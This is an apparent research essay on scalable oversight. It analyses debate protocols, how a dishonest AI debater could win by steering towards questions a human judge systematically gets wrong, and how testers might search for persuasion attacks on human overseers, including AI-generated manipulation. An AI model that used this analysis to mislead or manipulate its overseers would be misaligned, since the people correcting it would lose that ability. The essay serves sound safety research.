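According to the UK AISI's research agenda, such methods generally aim to reduce hard problems to easier ones where we can rely on human judgment. To prove anything, theorists have to say exactly how reliable that judgment is. They usually treat the human judge, H, as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as an oracle whose answers can be random. In its protocol, debater A writes out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, and debater B may challenge any step. People then judge only the challenged step, so human work need not grow with the length of the argument.

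In one example, A reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. A also estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw is there. If B challenges this estimate, the system asks raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The raters don't have to agree with each other, because A only has to predict accurately how many of them will see the flaw.

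But that also means A wins by predicting the raters' judgments, whether or not those judgments are right. If three quarters of the raters share a misconception about what makes a study flawed, the protocol will reproduce it. The theorem guarantees only the conclusion that people would have reached by checking everything.

The theorem for doubly-efficient debate requires its own version of stability. If the probability that H says yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of a final yes must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. If K is 3 and H's answers shift by at most one percentage point, the outcome must shift by less than three points. But if H answers a single question with a firm yes instead of a firm no, δ is 1, and the condition no longer limits how much the outcome can change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list errors on a subset of questions as an open problem.

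Prover-estimator debate is no more tolerant of human error. Stability limits how much damage small uncertainties can do when the debaters combine many parts, but the protocol treats H's answer in the last round as the truth. The paper says future protocols should address systematic human error.

### How errors on 1% of questions can decide everything

Suppose a debate about transit plans could end on any of 10,000 small questions, and H always gets the same 100 of them wrong. If debates reach their final question without regard to H's mistakes, H decides wrongly 1% of the time. In training, honest debaters win 99% of their debates, so the model still learns to be honest.

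The result changes if a dishonest debater can choose the final question. Suppose any of 50 questions could support a false claim. If H's mistakes are spread evenly, the chance that H gets at least one of the 50 wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 300 questions it is about 95%. The debater doesn't need to know H's mistakes in advance, because training rewards whatever wins, and over many debates the model will come to favour the questions on which lies succeed. It can then win almost every debate even though H still answers 99% of the questions correctly, and a vote among copies of H wouldn't stop it.

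Both protocols give a debater some of this choice. In doubly-efficient debate, B picks which step to challenge, and in prover-estimator debate, Alice picks which part to pursue.

A liar cannot exploit random errors in this way. If H answers every question wrongly 1% of the time by chance, no question is better for a lie than any other.

### Letting an opponent overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both debate protocols, suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that H is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then replace H's answers with his own on any questions he chooses, as long as they make up no more than ε of the distribution.

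With ε at 1%, Bob could overrule H on 100 of the 10,000 transit questions, if all are equally likely. If Alice's case for a bad plan rests on one of H's mistakes, Bob can replace that answer and her case fails. But he can also overrule correct answers, so a good plan that depends on a single question would fail too. A good plan that needs a majority of 301 supporting answers would survive, because 201 would remain after Bob overruled 100. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that withstands errors on a share ε of the questions. Irving was less sure what would happen with realistic limits on computing power.

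Bob also has to be consistent, or he could overrule different answers whenever it suited him. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts. The system asks this frozen copy whether to overrule each answer, and tests it on random questions to make sure it doesn't overrule too often. The drawback is that the copy has to work out a great deal in advance.

The table compares how the three approaches handle different kinds of human error.

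| Approach | Random errors | Fixed errors, rare and in unknown places | Fixed errors that debaters can find and steer towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Covered, if small changes in H's answers have a limited effect on the outcome | Open problem | Not covered |
| Prover-estimator debate | H's final answer counts as the truth | Left for future work | Not covered |
| Irving's overruling rule | Left to the debate protocol it extends | Covered up to a share ε | Covered only if they stay within ε on the questions that debaters really ask |

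Irving considers the choice of distribution a serious problem. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could ask them very strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. The gullible clerk had the same weakness. The designers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask. But they would then have to assume that H is almost always right about questions unlike any that people normally face.

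Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no correct answer to compare H's with. He also suspected that Bob might have too much power. Any one topic involves only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer relevant to it. For example, if only 60 of the 10,000 transit questions concerned the tunnel, Alice could never establish anything about it.

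Irving replied that designers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on larger teams of experts with more time, and can estimate ε by comparison with those answers if they know the distribution. Otherwise he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing". This would make the system about as tolerant of human error as it could be while still making progress, but the people its developers actually employ may err more or less than that.

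## How could one test whether a human is secure enough?

Christiano estimated that 10⁸ ordinary queries would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and in 2018 he described a search that could refute this.

### A brute-force search

By Christiano's rounded figures, one person who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. At that rate, the ten people would need 50 years to write 10⁸ random queries. But they could look for queries that seem likely to cause trouble. Christiano guessed that even a little selection would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often, which would cut the 50 years to between five years and about three weeks.

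Testers can generate many queries from one idea, but H would need to read only the promising ones. Christiano suggested mixing this work with the collection of training data. H might then not know which messages were tests, which matters because someone who expects a trick in every message is probably harder to fool than someone doing routine work. He said he would be surprised if testers found an attack on a careful overseer, and that if they did, the designers could probably strengthen the overseer.

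The 30-second figure suits a worker who answers short, separate messages. Conversations in the first of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues typically lasted 14 minutes. An attack that needs a conversation of that length takes 28 times as long to try, and ten people would need more than a thousand years to try 10⁸ of these attacks.

### What a clean result would show

Suppose the testers draw n queries at random from µ, Christiano's distribution of ordinary queries, and find no attacks. If attacks make up a share p of µ, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the share of attacks is below about 3/n.

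| Clean random queries | Time for ten people | Upper limit on the share of attacks | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year | 1.5 in a million | 19 |
| 10⁸ | 50 years | 3 in 100 million | 25 |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ years | 1 in 10³⁰ | 100 |

No search of this kind could show that H is safe on anything like 10³⁰ queries, a number Christiano didn't trust. Even a search of 10⁸ queries can miss attacks. An attack with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per query would escape 37% of searches of that size, and reducing this to 5% would take three times as many queries. A million different attacks, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, would together make up one query in a billion, and a search of 10⁸ would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

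An attacker needs only one of that million and doesn't have to draw it from µ. They can copy a known scam, learn from H's replies, or practise on a model of H, as the adversary in the reward games did with a model of the players.

Hand-picking queries makes a search better at finding attacks, but makes the result harder to interpret if it finds none. Two million hand-picked queries are equivalent to 20 million random ones if hand-picking raises the success rate tenfold, and to 2 billion if it raises the rate a thousandfold. But nobody knows how much it raises the rate, and any increase applies only to the kinds of attack the testers had in mind. For other kinds, hand-picked queries could be less likely to succeed than random ones. It would make sense to run both a random search and a hand-picked one and report the results separately.

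### Who decides that an attack worked?

Software can detect when H hands over a secret file, but a bad judgment made in good faith is much harder to detect. If a false argument persuades H to approve an unsafe tunnel, it may also persuade a judge who reads it to record H's answer as correct.

If 90% of the attacks that work on H also work on the judge, the search will record only a tenth of its successes. A search of 10⁸ queries that recorded no successes would then put an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the share of attacks, ten times the figure in the table. The same problem can arise when testers choose which messages to try on H, because a message that would fool H may look harmless to the testers too.

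Counting manipulative phrases won't show whether an attack worked. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which analyses 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems, reports that existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics fail to track how far people's beliefs moved. Language models could predict the movement moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but that accounts for only about 9% to 25% of the variation, so a model would also be a poor judge of whether an attack had worked.

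A safer test would use questions whose answers the designers already know and compare H's answers with and without the attacker's message. The testers could also show the judge only H's answer, not the message. For questions without known answers, they could explain to H afterwards exactly how the message worked and ask whether H still stands by the answer. This check fits Christiano's view of what makes an argument unreasonably convincing, but it would miss an argument that survives every review.

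### What testers may do to a person

Experimenters already try to steer people while following ethical rules. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) warned participants about contentious topics, let them stop at any time and told them afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, explained their study to participants at the end and let them withdraw their data.

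Those safeguards are reasonable for trying to change someone's opinion of social media. They would hardly justify searching for threats that work, or for a thought experiment that makes H panic, because every success would harm somebody. H also can't agree to a particular trick in advance without spoiling it. H could agree in general to being deceived in tests where sabotage has no real consequences, but might then take the tests less seriously.

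Explaining the test to H afterwards may not undo its effect either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Testers would have to keep checking on H and still avoid some of the attacks a real attacker would try first.

### Letting models write the attacks

AI systems can write candidate attacks much faster than ten people, and they persuade better than elite debaters. An all-human red team could therefore miss attacks that a person with an AI system would find.

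Experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in 2025 show how such a search could work. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much each reply will change a person's mind. In new conversations, the persuading AI system wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points for two open models. For one of them, a small model, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9. The most advanced models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar to leave much choice.

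A model that had learned from real changes of mind could choose messages that were more persuasive to new people. This is encouraging for testers, but it also suggests that H could be manipulated in the same way. However, picking the best of 12 replies applies less than four bits of selection, so the result is little evidence of what a search through millions of replies could achieve.

If the predictions held up at that scale, a model could reduce 10⁸ messages to the 10,000 most promising, which H could answer in about two weeks. But H would never see any dangerous messages that the model ranked low.

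### Do attacks on a stand-in carry over?

A cheaper method is to have a language model play the person. The model doesn't tire, testers don't need its consent in the usual sense, and they can reset it after every attempt. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model only instructed to act like a person is a poor substitute.

For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite challenges to their opinions and publicly mark replies that changed their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

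GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had worked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that hadn't. But the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so a vote among several models would not fix the problem. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded more to new material. A search that relied on these models could therefore discard attacks that would work on H.

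The comparison is imperfect because a poster may have ignored a good reply, and the models' only information about each poster was the post. A stand-in trained on H's own answers might do better.

Moore and colleagues found that repetition alone could sway some stand-ins. A persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false moved one stand-in by 89 percentage points on whether governments should be able to censor the internet, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. Among six persuaders, the repeater ranked second on one kind of instructed stand-in and first on another, so attackers who trained against these stand-ins would learn to repeat themselves.

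Moore and colleagues also built a stand-in that keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it after every message. The repeater came last against this stand-in. An AI judge scored the stand-in 81 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the instructed stand-ins. But all three stand-ins had almost the same error when predicting what matched individuals had done. The researchers left open whether persuaders that do well on a stand-in also do well on people.

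How researchers measure the match between a person and a model of that person also matters. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with such models, called digital twins, across 19 preregistered studies. It measures both how close each answer is and how well the twins capture the differences between people. If most people score a transit plan between 60 and 70, a twin that always predicts 65 will be within five points for those people, but it won't show who is easier to persuade. Researchers looking for one person's weaknesses need a twin that captures what is peculiar to that person.

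An attacker can also fail against a stand-in but succeed against people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 failed to persuade a rational bot but persuaded human participants, who may have been more cooperative or easier to persuade. Wachowiak and colleagues steered people to a hidden goal in 65.4% of cases and language models in 34.7%, although they tested the models on a wider set of situations.

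*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuader trained on one simulated person also worked on models not used in its training. This is weak evidence that the persuader would work on H, because models resemble each other more than they resemble people.

Testers should therefore treat an attack found on a stand-in as a candidate to try on H. If it works on H, it reveals a real vulnerability, regardless of how it was found. A stand-in's resistance to every attack is very weak evidence that H is secure.

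Iterated amplification gives testers another reason to attack a model of H. The model will answer questions in the next round, so an attack that works on the model is a problem for the finished system even if it would not work on H.

### How much can designers strengthen the person?

Suppose the tests do find attacks. Christiano's remedy was to strengthen the overseer, and a few experiments suggest how much that might achieve.

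In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict words, imitate good answers and pick whichever reply a reward model would prefer. Some examples show how a model can learn to persuade or manipulate. Afterwards, each of the 274 participants dealt with an AI system that either asked them to give to charity, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or recommended hotels while promoting some as "featured".

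The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% compared with a video on the history of AI (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If an attacker would otherwise succeed half the time, the tutorial would reduce that to about 37%. If successes are rare, the attacker would need about 1.7 times as many attempts, which adds less than one bit of security.

The interval runs from a large benefit to almost none. Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session as the tutorial, so the trial doesn't show how quickly the benefit fades or whether a refresher would restore it. The tutorial also reduced giving to the charity, so part of the effect may be general reluctance. H would need to reject bad arguments more often than good ones. Fan and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't reliably reduce their influence, so a warning alone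 may achieve little.

A second opinion helped more. Wachowiak and colleagues asked 120 people to choose a job candidate, an investment or a business strategy, or to decide which files a coding assistant could open. In some conversations, the AI system helping them had a hidden aim. Half the conditions added an adviser, a weaker model that read the conversation and could send the person private warnings. With the adviser, the attacking AI's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%, so the average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 3.3, a gain of about one bit of security.

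The adviser was a standard model with simple instructions, and the attacker hadn't trained against it. A determined attacker would look for arguments that neither the person nor the adviser finds suspicious. The improvement for hiring was smaller, at 19 percentage points, and could have been due to chance.

Honest helpers also lost some influence. Their success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the adviser sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of trade-offs for an attempt to steer the person. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's fear of the worst case and cast suspicion on helpers who sensibly recommended the option with the best average return. An attacker who wants H to reject a good plan could use an adviser like this.

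Limiting contact with the attacker should also help, but perhaps less than designers would hope. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Restricting H to one message would therefore remove only about a third of the conversation's persuasive effect.

When H answers may matter more than how long the exchange lasts. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message. About half hardly moved, ending an average of four points closer to the persuader's side. The others moved by an average of 44 points, shifting a lot early on and partly returning later. A strict time limit could force H to answer when H's judgment is at its worst, whereas a pause before the final answer might let some of the effect wear off.

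Recruiting H from the half whose views hardly changed may not make H secure. Each person discussed only one claim, so the results don't show whether these people are hard to persuade in general or just held firm views on that subject. Some may also have resisted out of stubbornness rather than good judgment.

### Attacking one person and then a group

Amplification has to keep working round after round, unlike any of these measures. The most direct test would be to attack one person, then a group built from such people, and compare how much effort each attack takes to succeed.

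The testers would first choose a task and define failure, such as approving a tunnel design with a known fatal flaw. Attackers would try to make one person fail, learning from each attempt. Other attackers with equal skill and information would then attack a group of ten whose members see only pieces of the report. Dividing the group's average number of attempts per successful attack by the individual's would measure how much security the group had added, with each doubling counting as one bit.

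A third set of attackers should face ten people who all read the whole report and vote, so that the testers can tell whether the benefit comes from splitting the report or just from using more people. The testers would also have to count how often each arrangement approves a good design, since a group could resist every attack by rejecting every design.

Even a simple version of this test would take a lot of work. Suppose attacks succeed once in 200 attempts on one person and once in 400 on the group. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this difference from luck at the usual 5% level, the testers would need about 33 successes against each, which means about 6,600 attempts on individuals and 13,200 on groups. If each group attempt takes ten people 15 minutes, the group attempts alone would take about 16 person-years.

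A big laboratory could pay for that. But if the simplest attack on H has 20 bits, 33 successes would take about 35 million attempts on individuals alone. The comparison is therefore practical only for people who are fairly easy to attack. The designers would have to assume that the same ratio holds for a more secure H. They would also need to repeat the comparison with groups of groups, since a gain in one round might not continue in later rounds.

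No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. The study by Wachowiak and colleagues similarly measures attacks on people with and without help, but the adviser read the whole conversation and was a different kind of agent from the person it protected.

### Christiano's two tests of meta-execution

In 2016 Christiano suggested two smaller experiments in which people would carry out meta-execution by hand. One would test whether people who handle an argument through pointers and small pieces can judge it at least as well as people who read it directly. The other would test whether a group can make decisions without any member encountering a chosen simple idea, even when an attacker tries to bring it up.

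Ought's 2020 study of film reviews comes closest to the test of arguments. It collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, with each judgment covering a single step. People who saw only the final claim did no better than chance, while judging the arguments step by step classified between 55% and 69% of claims correctly under the settings Ought reports.

That shows isolated judges can learn something from an argument, but not that they judge it as well as people who read all of it. The experts who read the whole review supplied the correct answers, so the test didn't compare the judges with them. Nobody searched for false arguments that would fool the judges. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said they had seen too much. Even a little extra context like that would matter a great deal in a test of whether isolation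 protects people.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) compares different ways of working with an AI system, using 233 participants and ten tasks. Participants who checked the system's work step by step did at least as well as the others on the three tasks where its advice was misleading, but worse on the seven where its advice was right. Each participant could follow all the steps, so this is evidence about dividing a judgment into steps, not about having people judge one step without seeing the rest.

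Christiano's test with a forbidden idea seems not to have been run. It would avoid most of the ethical problems because the idea could be harmless, such as a harbour. An attacker would submit transit reports designed to make workers read, write or think about a harbour, while the group tried to reach sound decisions about the plans. Software could search the messages for the word, and interviewers could ask the workers afterwards what they had thought about. The number of attempts the attacker needed per success would measure how well the method contains an idea.

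A harmless idea is probably easier to contain than a harmful one, because workers have no particular urge to pass it on. If the group couldn't keep out even the idea of a harbour, it would be hard to believe it could keep out a very persuasive argument for sabotage.

### Results for and against the claim

Christiano's 2016 claim is about human attackers, so a direct test would pay skilled people to attack H. The designers would have to describe H in advance, say what counts as failure, and define "reliably", perhaps as an attack working more than half the time. The attackers should know all of this, have weeks to prepare and earn more when they succeed.

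If H seldom failed under these conditions, and successful attacks seldom worked a second time, that would be good evidence for the claim. A message that worked on most people who fit the description of H would be strong evidence against it. Repeating an attack on H is not a fair test, because H will remember the trick and a copy of H would not. The testers could try the attack on another person with the same briefing, though that person may have different weaknesses.

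One successful attack doesn't necessarily settle the question, since the designers may be able to repair H. A new team should then attack the repaired version. Christiano's confidence in strengthening the overseer looks justified if each repair makes the next attack much harder, but not if every team breaks the new version about as quickly as the last.

The claim that amplification can build on H needs different evidence. A short attack that fits inside one of the small questions workers can't avoid would count heavily against it, even if no long argument fooled H. If a search of 10⁸ queries found no such attack, one would be less likely to exist. The comparison of individuals and groups would provide stronger support if the attackers' work at least doubled in each of several rounds. If the ratio instead fell towards one, H would probably have the kind of weakness Christiano called an obstruction.
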